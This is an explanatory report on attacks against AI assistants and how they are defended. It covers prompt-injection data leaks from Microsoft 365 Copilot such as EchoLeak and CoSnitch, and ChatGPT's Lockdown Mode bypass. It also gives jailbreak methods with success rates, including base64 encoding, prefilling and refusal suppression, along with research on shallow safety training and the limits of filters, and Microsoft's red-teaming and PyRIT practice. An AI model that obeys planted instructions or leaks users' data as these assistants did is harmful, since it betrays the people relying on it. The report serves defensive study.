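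The red team attributed the failure to insufficient safety training. The model could read and act on the words in the picture, but it was less likely to refuse them there. The team did not name the model or publish success rates, so the case shows that this gap can exist but not how common it is. The team also tested the model on its own, not a finished product such as Copilot.

Harmful words in an image will also get past a finished product's input classifier if it checks only typed text, so the provider needs a classifier that can read images too.

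### Why a model confuses data with instructions

In the GitHub Copilot study, the models stopped refusing harmful requests once the requests became material to process. Indirect prompt injection relies on the opposite error. A third party plants instructions in material the assistant reads, and the model follows them when it should only process the material.

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise the week's email, the model receives the emails as text, just like the system message and the employee's request. It has learned in training that some parts of the text usually deserve more weight, but nothing forces it to treat the emails purely as information. It has to infer from wording and context which sentences are instructions meant for it.

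That is difficult because ordinary documents are full of instructions. An email may ask its reader to send some figures by Friday. An assistant summarizing the email should mention the request without carrying it out, unless the employee has also told it to do whatever the email asks. A rule to ignore every instruction in a document would therefore make the assistant less useful, and the model would still have to interpret language to apply it.

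Conventional software has had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as code. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that prompts can't be treated as strictly because they are free-form language, which has no fixed structure to check against.

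Developers can still make the distinction clearer. Reddy and Gujral recommend putting markers around text from outside the organisation and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. But the model receives the markers and the instruction as text too, so this defence is probabilistic, like a classifier, and fails whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed what this confusion could lead to. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral later reconstructed the case from public accounts.

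One attack on Copilot began with an email from outside the company. Its instructions read like an ordinary business request to the recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions then led Copilot to put confidential details in a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address, as it would to display an image, sending the details to the attacker.

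The attack also had to get past two more safeguards. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser was set to load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to click anything. The attack worked only if the victim used Copilot and Copilot selected the attacker's email as relevant. Someone with no account at the company could then obtain material that the victim was allowed to read.

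*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot that predates EchoLeak, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There, too, a malicious email led Copilot to search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link, but the data was sent out only if the victim clicked. This case suggests that such attacks were already practical before EchoLeak, although Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered them theoretical. It also suggests that EchoLeak's main advance was to remove the need for a click.

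Microsoft began repairs in the spring of 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Those options address the cause more directly than a better link filter does, but they also prevent Copilot from summarising the messages they block.

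The same team has since found more routes. Aim Security became part of Cato Networks, and on December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three further zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how each began with an unread email and how the data then left the company:

| What carried the data out | Date of Microsoft's fix |
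|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in an area meant to have no network access | September 17, 2026 |
| A document that Copilot created and Microsoft's systems later processed | November 11, 2026 |
| An image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched | November 15, 2026 |

Microsoft rated the first of these flaws critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cato knows of no affected customers. Two of the three routes depended on Copilot's ability to write files and run code, the kinds of ability that distinguish a coding agent from a chatbot.

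### How a leak differs from a jailbreak

Leaks differ from jailbreaks in their victims and in what a safeguard can recognise. A leak can consist entirely of things Copilot is supposed to do, such as searching email, summarising a document and displaying an image. A confidential sales figure is harmless on the employee's screen and becomes harmful only when it reaches the attacker. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous subjects therefore gives little protection against leaks, and a classifier that looks for violence or hate speech will find nothing to block.

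Leaks are easier to defend against in one way, because the data needs an exit and engineers can close a known exit with a deterministic defence. They have no equivalent repair for a jailbreak, because the person asking for the harmful answer is also the intended recipient of the assistant's answers. In the GitHub Copilot study, the harmful text was in the user's own project as soon as the agent wrote it. The provider therefore has to stop the model from writing the text or detect it in the file.

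This difference also affects how people report the two problems. EchoLeak and CoSnitch each have an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft could announce when it had fixed them. Kumar and Maple instead reported a success rate. Because that rate reflects how several models behave over a whole session, a single patch is unlikely to bring it to zero.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. One of them doesn't fit neatly into either category. It let an attacker make a link that opened Copilot and immediately ran the attacker's prompt. The victim had to click the link but didn't have to approve the prompt, and Copilot treated it as the victim's own request.

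The fault was in the application, which accepted instructions from a link as if the user had typed and sent them. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly would have followed them, because they arrived in the place reserved for the user's words. This case differed from a typical indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in a document, and from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to obtain something forbidden.

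The second flaw let the attacker extract data. Users can connect Copilot to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and their calendar. The attacker's prompt could tell Copilot to look up private information there and include it in a request for a web page on the attacker's server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password. Varonis points out that Gmail was working properly, since the user had authorised Copilot to read the messages.

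The third flaw was an ordinary indirect injection. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, the instructions could add an entry to Copilot's memory, which carries information between conversations. The entry remained after the user changed passwords, signed out or switched devices. The user had to find and delete it by hand, which the United Nations University warns most people never do. Varonis showed that such an entry could lead Copilot to describe a known security flaw as harmless, so the victim might get bad advice long after visiting the page.

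Microsoft reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. These attempts use links that fill in a prompt for the user. In Microsoft's example, the link is behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and the hidden instruction promotes a particular cloud computing provider, so the user gets biased advice rather than losing data.

Varonis found the first flaw by questioning Copilot about itself. Copilot declined to help, saying that a link could not run a prompt without the user's involvement. The researchers kept asking why, and while explaining, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that allowed a link to do this.

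Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them about eight months later, on August 18, 2026, compared with about four months for EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and notes that users did not have to install anything. TechRadar could not establish how the fix works and speculated that Microsoft had instructed Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That change alone would not have stopped an attacker who already knew about the setting from using it.

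Varonis has seen no sign that criminals used the attack. The company sells data security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft issued a fix, which supports the main finding. That attack affected the consumer product, but Varonis had also found SearchLeak, another attack that began with a click on a link. The Next Web reported that SearchLeak worked against the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot despite that product's additional safeguards.

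### The bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A provider can try to block many of the routes by which data could be stolen at once, instead of waiting for someone to find each one. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or turns off features such as live web browsing, file downloads and agent mode. An injected instruction may still influence the model, but the model should have far fewer ways to send data to an attacker.

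In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around the setting. ChatGPT can preview a web page whose code appears in a conversation. Because such code may be malicious, OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox, an isolated area that kept it away from the user's ChatGPT data and asked for approval before contacting outside sites. However, the sandbox still allowed pop-up windows, which opened outside it. ChatGPT tried to intercept them, but Check Point found a way to avoid this.

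Lockdown Mode no longer restricted a page that escaped in this way. According to Check Point, an attacker could have used such a page to steal data, deliver malware or show a fake login page in a place that users tend to trust. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT, and in the worst case the window would open without the user doing anything.

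This gap was in the permissions of the web page around the model, so better judgement by the model about which instructions to follow would not have fixed it. Even a deterministic defence covers only the exits that the engineers have thought of and closed correctly. OpenAI added further protections on its own servers after Check Point reported the problem.

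## Why does safety training leave these openings?

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and then to follow instructions. Safety training comes late and uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This makes refusals more likely, but it doesn't remove what the model already knows about subjects such as explosives. Some explanations of why refusals fail concern the way current models learn. Others are mathematical arguments that certain kinds of training or filtering can never be complete.

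### Competing goals and mismatched coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text naturally as well as for being safe, so a user can write a request in which refusing would conflict with those other goals, as with a false pretext. The second is mismatched generalisation, which means the model's abilities cover more situations than its safety training does. Requests in base64 or little-used languages exploit this mismatch.

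To test the role of competing objectives, the researchers gave GPT-4 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-team tests. GPT-4 complied with seven when told to begin its answer with words of agreement, and with two when told to begin with only a greeting. This suggests that the agreement itself mattered, since a refusal would not follow naturally from it. When told not to use common refusal phrases, GPT-4 complied with eight requests, and when that instruction was reversed, it complied with none. The effect was weaker on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which complied with no requests when told to begin with agreement and five when told not to use refusal phrases.

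The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests in base64. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer, and in 29 cases it misunderstood the request or went off topic. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding but not to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

Attacks that combined the two principles worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4. On both GPT-4 and Claude, each request succeeded with at least one of the 28 attacks. Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover and the conflict between goals is part of the training objective. The published method on which GPT-4's training was based rewards the model for staying close to its earlier behaviour, even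 during the stage that teaches safety.

These explanations are useful for designing attacks, but they are hard to disprove. After almost any successful jailbreak, someone can point to a goal that outweighed safety or a situation that training missed. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their explanation a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not well enough understood.

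Tests on newer models partly support the mismatched generalisation explanation. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The success rate was 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% when it was combined with others. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to resist familiar techniques separately but not together. Their test used only 70 prompts, and the two rates correspond to one and five of seven subject categories, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The techniques included an educational pretext and an expert role, which exploit competing objectives, so the result can't isolate the effect of mismatched generalisation.

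A much larger study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques. Role-play, attempts to suppress refusals and machine-optimised strings were still among the most effective, as they had been in 2023. Models also had their own weak points. Base64 methods made attacks 4.4 times as successful on a recent Qwen model, made by Alibaba, that was among the three safest overall. As Wei and colleagues had predicted, larger models were not consistently safer, and in most of the model families the larger versions were more vulnerable.

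### Training that mostly changes the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a more specific explanation. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The model then refuses in ordinary use, but if something makes it begin a harmful answer, it may continue as if it had never had safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

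Researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma before and after safety training, using 330 harmful instructions. Without safety training, the Llama model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its answers begin with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Those few words made the models without safety training look almost as safe as the models with it. The researchers also measured how much safety training changed each model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer, and found the largest changes in the first few tokens.

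The researchers then reversed the experiment by giving the trained models the opening of a harmful answer, a method called prefilling. After five such tokens, Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. Further training on examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals cut this to 2.8%, with little loss of general ability. It also made the model more resistant to machine-optimised strings, but these still succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same benchmark. Shallow training therefore explains part of the model's weakness to such strings, but probably not all of it.

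Shallow training may also explain why later training can undo refusals so quickly. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates on harmful examples, and its predictions changed most at the start of its answers. Training for other purposes can also weaken refusals. Li and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate another model's reasoning gave harmful answers to 58.6% of requests in one test, compared with 7.9% for the original.

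Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training stays shallow because its examples rarely show a model recovering from a harmful opening. People don't naturally write answers that begin with bomb instructions and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also rarely produces harmful openings, so training has few chances to penalise what would follow them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training changes a model less where its predictions are already confident and correct. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest, so safety training has little left to correct there. The proof assumes that the model predicts these later words with near certainty. In the models the researchers measured, the average probability of the next token rose to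 only about one half, which they treat as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

Their experiments also show that depth is only part of the problem. A short harmful passage inserted into a refusal, even after many tokens, could turn the rest of the answer harmful. The model tends to stay consistent with the preceding text, which keeps ordinary answers coherent but also keeps a harmful answer going. Given these results, the researchers propose training models to recover at any point in an answer.

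### Are recent models still shallow?

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 models that anyone can download. The 179 requests were mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful for a request if any of 115 attempts produced an answer that two automated judges both rated as seriously helpful. By this generous measure, success rates were close to 100% for most of the large recent models. Larger models were generally no safer.

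However, a general phrase of agreement, such as an offer to help, worked on only 19.6% of requests on average across six recent models. The most effective kind of opening worked on 73.7%. Recent models' protection no longer seems to depend on the first few words alone, but a more elaborate opening can still defeat it.

Reasoning before answering can also help. Struppek and colleagues succeeded on only 25% of requests when they supplied the start of the larger gpt-oss model's reasoning, but on at least 99% when they made the model skip its reasoning. Skill at reasoning isn't enough, though. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that models with strong reasoning scores generally did poorly on safety tests, and that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models did especially badly.

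Li and colleagues also tested commercial models through their APIs. These are the shares of requests from one public collection that produced harmful responses:

| Model | Plain request | With a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

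Claude's API allowed developers to supply the start of the model's answer, so its result is strong evidence of deeper protection. The result for GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret because the researchers adapted Claude's message format for it, and OpenAI's API may not have treated the supplied text as the start of the answer.

Ordinary users of Copilot and ChatGPT can't write the beginning of the assistant's reply, so these rates don't apply to the finished products. Shallow training still matters there because a user can try to get a compliant opening through the request. Machine-optimised strings are usually designed to do this. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traced their effect to how the model processes a few tokens just before the answer begins.

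*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a clear sign of harm in a model's internal values, even deep into a harmful answer, when the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn were inserted. Safety training may therefore leave a model better able to recognise harm than its answers suggest, and a safeguard could use this sign by reading the internal values. Another approach is to make the model assess the request and record a decision before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes current models as still shallow, found that this moved the main effect of training from the opening words of a refusal to the assessment.

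### A theorem about long prompts

Better training might correct these particular weaknesses. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it can protect a model against every prompt.

They start by giving every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

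P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make α very small, but the theorem assumes α stays above zero.

A prompt changes these weights, because text that is more typical of one source makes it more likely that the same source will produce what follows. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

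α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. The theorem assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the text gets, meaning that each new sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of P₋(s) / P₊(s) by more than some fixed amount β on average. The odds in favour of the bad source then grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

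Suppose that α is one in a million and each sentence the attacker writes multiplies the odds of the bad source by ten. After six sentences the two sources are about equally likely, and after eight the bad one is about 100 times as likely as the other. If better training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences.

The theorem also assumes that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

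(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Protective instructions at the start, such as a system message, increase the prompt length an attacker needs by an amount roughly proportional to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. If the provider generates n answers and selects the best, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of n.

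The proof splits a model's probabilities into two parts, which is always possible, but it also assumes that one part stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the other. A small chance of one harmful sentence doesn't show that such a part exists. The scores also apply only to the next sentence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a long, accurate set of weapon instructions. The theorem would not apply if training removed the behaviour entirely, or if the product accepted only prompts shorter than the attack requires.

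The theorem also doesn't show that the prompt is easy to find. The proof builds it from P₋, which a real attacker can't access. Wolf and colleagues tested a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2 to show an undesirable trait and then prompting the original model with the copy's text. In the main test, which used statements about agreeableness, roughly three sentences were enough to change the original's behaviour. The trait was mild and the researchers could copy and retrain the model, so the test doesn't show that dangerous instructions are as easy to extract from a closed model.

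The theorem also does not establish whether outside filters must fail. An input classifier might easily recognise a prompt made from text that shows bad behaviour, and an output classifier could still block the answer. Selecting the best of several answers is a weaker safeguard because it has to return one of them, while a filter can withhold them all.

### What a filter can't recognise

Wei and colleagues concluded from attacks such as base64 encoding that safeguards, including filters, must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical version of this argument.

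Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a form of cryptography in which a message is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to unlock. An attacker locks a harmful instruction this way and hides it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to unlock it, but a much faster filter doesn't. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the researchers show that there is a model, and a matching source of harmful prompts, for which no such filter can tell the two kinds apart. Blocking strange-looking text wouldn't help, because the hidden message is encoded in the choice of ordinary words.

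This proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter's makers can query the model but not examine its internal workings. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they specially constructed for the proof may behave in a contrived way, so they haven't shown that the models behind Copilot could carry out the attack. But *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes exploiting the difference in power between lightweight filters and the main models in deployed products.

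A provider could use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues say this would be expensive and the provider would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy. The proof doesn't cover safeguards that read the model's internal values, so a provider with access to those values could use such a safeguard instead.

They also prove a limit for output filters, including some that run for longer than the model. This limit applies only when harm is difficult to judge, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They accept that an output filter is simple to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it presumably is with plain instructions for a firebomb.

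*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reaches a broader conclusion about output filters. If the user can tell the model to encode its answer in any reversible way, any permitted text might be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the code would have to allow everything or block everything. The argument requires a model that can apply any such code accurately, which is more realistic when the model can run programs. The researchers acknowledge that this strict result doesn't apply to a filter that examines the request and the answer together.

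Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no filter can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real virus scanners face a similar difficulty, but they still catch many malicious programs.

Harmless answers can also add up to something harmful, as with the split tasks in the Talos logs. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is made of functions that may each have legitimate uses, so no filter could recognise the plan from one answer. Splitting the task helps a skilled attacker more than a beginner, because the user needs to know which parts to request and how to combine them. In the extreme case, a model can safely supply every letter of the alphabet, because a user who could arrange the letters into forbidden instructions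 would already know the instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring to reduce risks that filters can't eliminate. Access controls can limit what untrusted users and documents can make an assistant do, even when no filter has detected the danger.

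## How does a red team probe an assistant before release?

Training and filtering cannot prevent every failure, so a provider has to look for the remaining ones before users find them. Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, does much of this work at the company. Red teams began as groups of cybersecurity experts who thought like hackers, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. Generative AI brought other hazards, such as biased answers and new ways to stir up discord, so Microsoft's team now looks for harmful content as well as ways to break in.

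### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm that the product could do in the real world, rather than with a list of known jailbreaks, because a clever attack may turn out to hurt nobody. To find the possible harms, testers ask what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, the same language model might help with a short story or summarise a patient's medical records. An invented detail that could improve the story could endanger the patient if it appeared in the summary.

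The testers then work back from each harm to the people who could cause it and the routes open to them. They describe what they find in five parts, which fit the email assistant from the start of this report as follows:

| Part | What the team records | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
| Actor | The person whose behaviour the testers imitate | A scammer who sends the user an email |
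| Techniques | How the attack works, with the steps needed to repeat it | Instructions hidden in the email tell the assistant to display a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model often fails to distinguish instructions from data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | A user who clicks may lose data or install malware |

The paper's full name for the third part is "tactics, techniques and procedures", a term from conventional security. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as learning how the system works. A technique is a method for completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps. Where possible, the team matches its findings to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks from the American research organisation MITRE. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

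Recording the weakness and the impact separately is useful because a repair may deal with only one of them. If the product team removes links from summaries, the scammer's attack fails, but the model still confuses instructions with data, and another attack can exploit that. EchoLeak worked partly because a filter for outside links missed one way of writing them. The impact can also grow while the weakness stays the same, for example if the assistant gains the ability to send email.

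The team tests finished products where it can, since some weaknesses are outside the model. In one operation, it examined an application that used generative AI to process video and included an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. An attacker could exploit the outdated copy to make the company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf, which Microsoft says could have led to greater privileges on the system. Security specialists have known about this type of flaw for years. It was in FFmpeg, so testers would not have found it by sending jailbreaks to the model.

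The product team can use a written procedure to reproduce the failure and check whether a repair works. Microsoft uses red teaming to identify possible harms, and other staff then measure how often they occur and add safeguards. The testers may then attack again, as they did over repeated rounds with Microsoft's small Phi-3 models.

### A finding and its repair

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes such a sequence for MAI-Image-1, which makes images from text. Its developers first tested the model without outside filters. It produced a limited set of harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. They then turned on classifiers for prompts and images and tried Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts. A few questionable images still got through, most of them mild or ambiguous, so the developers added more detectors. The improved filters blocked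 additional images in a test on a public benchmarking platform.

A final review focused on child safety. It found that the model sometimes included children in a picture when the prompt hadn't mentioned them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. This was not a jailbreak, and the pictures might be innocent, but the developers made the filter more sensitive to reduce the chance of showing children in a worrying situation. They accepted that this would cause some false positives.

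This account is useful because it shows how a test changed a product and includes the downside of the change. But it gives no failure rates, so an outsider can't judge how much each step achieved. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand and found "only a very small number" that might be harmful.

### More operations and a wider job

Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations by the AI Red Team from 2021 to October 2024. These covered over 100 products, including bare models, copilots, plugins and applications. The pace has since risen, from 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft.

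The number of products has grown too. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. The AI Red Team probably tested only a minority of these, although the two periods don't match exactly and one operation can cover several products. The team concentrates on technology that is new or could do a lot of damage. For the rest, Microsoft relies on the product teams' own assessments and a central system for running standard tests.

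Agents, which accounted for about 30% of those reviews, have changed the work most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why testers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its answers. An agent may reply politely while one of its tools sends confidential data to an attacker, and a tester who reads only the reply will conclude that the attack failed.

The book recommends several tests. Testers compare what the agent can do with what its developers say it can do, which may reveal undeclared tools. They try to push it past its limits on authority, data, resources and time. They plant something harmful at one point, trigger it later and trace how far the effects spread. They also send the agent's tools malformed or extreme values, sometimes several at once. After a successful attack, they check whether they can work out what happened from the system's own records,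 and if they can't, they have found a second fault.

Microsoft's guidance for agents now covers tool misuse, agents that gain permissions they shouldn't have, and agents that interfere with one another. Its AI Red Team has built expertise in memory poisoning, which CoSnitch used to plant false entries in Copilot's memory. The team has also worked on ways to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has built into an openly available model.

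Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that can send emails, attach files and arrange meetings for the user. Before its release, the AI Red Team and the staff who review sensitive products identified three main risks: jailbreaks and injected instructions, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work. The developers wrote tests for each risk and added safeguards. Cowork must now get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It can access only data that the user can access.

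Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but it doesn't say what Cowork was more resistant than or give any rates. The exception for permission in the original instructions saves the user from approving every step of a task, but it requires Cowork to interpret correctly what the user agreed to. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026, before the general release to customers in June, so that early use could reveal problems the tests had missed.

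### Automated attacks with PyRIT

No team could do all this by hand. In 2024, Microsoft announced PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, a free and openly available set of programs that its own red team uses heavily. PyRIT can send prepared prompts or run a loop with three parts. The target is the system under test, the attacker is a language model that writes the messages, and the judge is usually another language model.

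A tester gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the target to produce a certain kind of forbidden content. The attacker writes a message, and PyRIT may convert it into another form, such as an encoding, before sending it. The judge then checks whether the target's reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the reply and the judgement to write its next message. The loop ends when the judge reports success or the attacker runs out of turns. PyRIT includes Crescendo and PAIR, so a tester can run either attack without rebuilding it.

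The loop can repeat an attack many times, which matters because a model's answers vary by chance. If an attack succeeds once in every 100 attempts on average, a person who tries it ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it work. A program that makes 500 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance, and it also gives the team a rough estimate of the failure rate. A failure that happens once in 100 attempts can still occur often in a product with millions of users.

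Automation also seems to help attackers succeed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation may not explain the whole difference, since people who can write an attack program may be more skilled. Each challenge also had a set goal, so participants didn't have to work out what might go wrong.

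The main gap in PyRIT's loop is that it searches for ways to reach a goal, but a person has to choose the goal. No one would have found the trampoline problem by telling an attacker model to get past the filters, because the prompt was harmless. The loop can also miss a failure that depends on several parts of a product, unless a tester has connected those parts to it. PyRIT can now judge an agent by its tool use as well as its text. This should catch an agent that replies politely while leaking data, but only if the tester has arranged for the judge to see how the agent uses its tools.

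The judge can also be wrong. According to Microsoft, language models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where a mistake could do serious harm. A judge may be misled by a detailed but useless answer about a dangerous chemical, or miss the one fact in a vague answer that an attacker lacked. Microsoft's researchers have found serious problems with common red-team measures and with using one AI system to grade another, and they warn that the results can be misleading.

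### What people still have to do

The most direct remedy for a weak judge is a subject expert. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, Microsoft recruited more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries. They and members of the public assessed the answers for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Clinicians also helped design large automated tests, which applied their knowledge to more conversations than they could have read themselves.

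One risk the developers identified was an answer that is correct but unsafe because the user left something out. Someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. A filter would not flag reassuring advice about a strained muscle. The developers designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, a safeguard that doesn't involve blocking or refusing.

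Most training data and safety tests are in English, so testers who speak only English may miss failures in other languages. Translating an English test isn't enough, because the same words can be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another. A local speaker may know that a phrase is a slur, or that a rumour has led to violence.

Tests don't always find a large gap between languages. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' later safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have a great deal of written material online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for languages with much less. The team used a less common language in another operation, which suggests that testers should check such languages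 too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers played people in distress over several turns of conversation with a chatbot. The actor in this case is a user in distress rather than an attacker, the weakness is poor safety training, and the impact is possible damage to the user's mental health. A reply with no forbidden content can still be cold or encourage the user to depend on the chatbot, so people have to judge how someone in distress would take it. The testers need support because they see far more disturbing material than most users do.

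Testers also play users who have no particular problem and make ordinary requests. In one test, they asked an image generator for a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning the sex of either. Microsoft uses this example to show that a model may draw all the secretaries as women and all the bosses as men. One such picture proves little, since some secretaries are women, so testers have to compare many pictures to see the bias. A program can produce the pictures, but people must decide what a fair result would look like.

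### Why a benchmark is not a red team

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so developers can use it to compare several models, or the same model before and after a change. A red team, which has no fixed set of questions, may spend weeks on one product, change its plan after each discovery and end with a list of failures that can't be compared with anyone else's.

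The AI Red Team's test of automated phone scams shows why Microsoft uses both. The team wanted to know whether a recent model could persuade people to do risky things. Existing benchmarks couldn't answer this because they were written before models were very persuasive. So the testers built a working example by connecting the model to programs that turned speech into text and text into natural-sounding speech. This showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people would fall for it.

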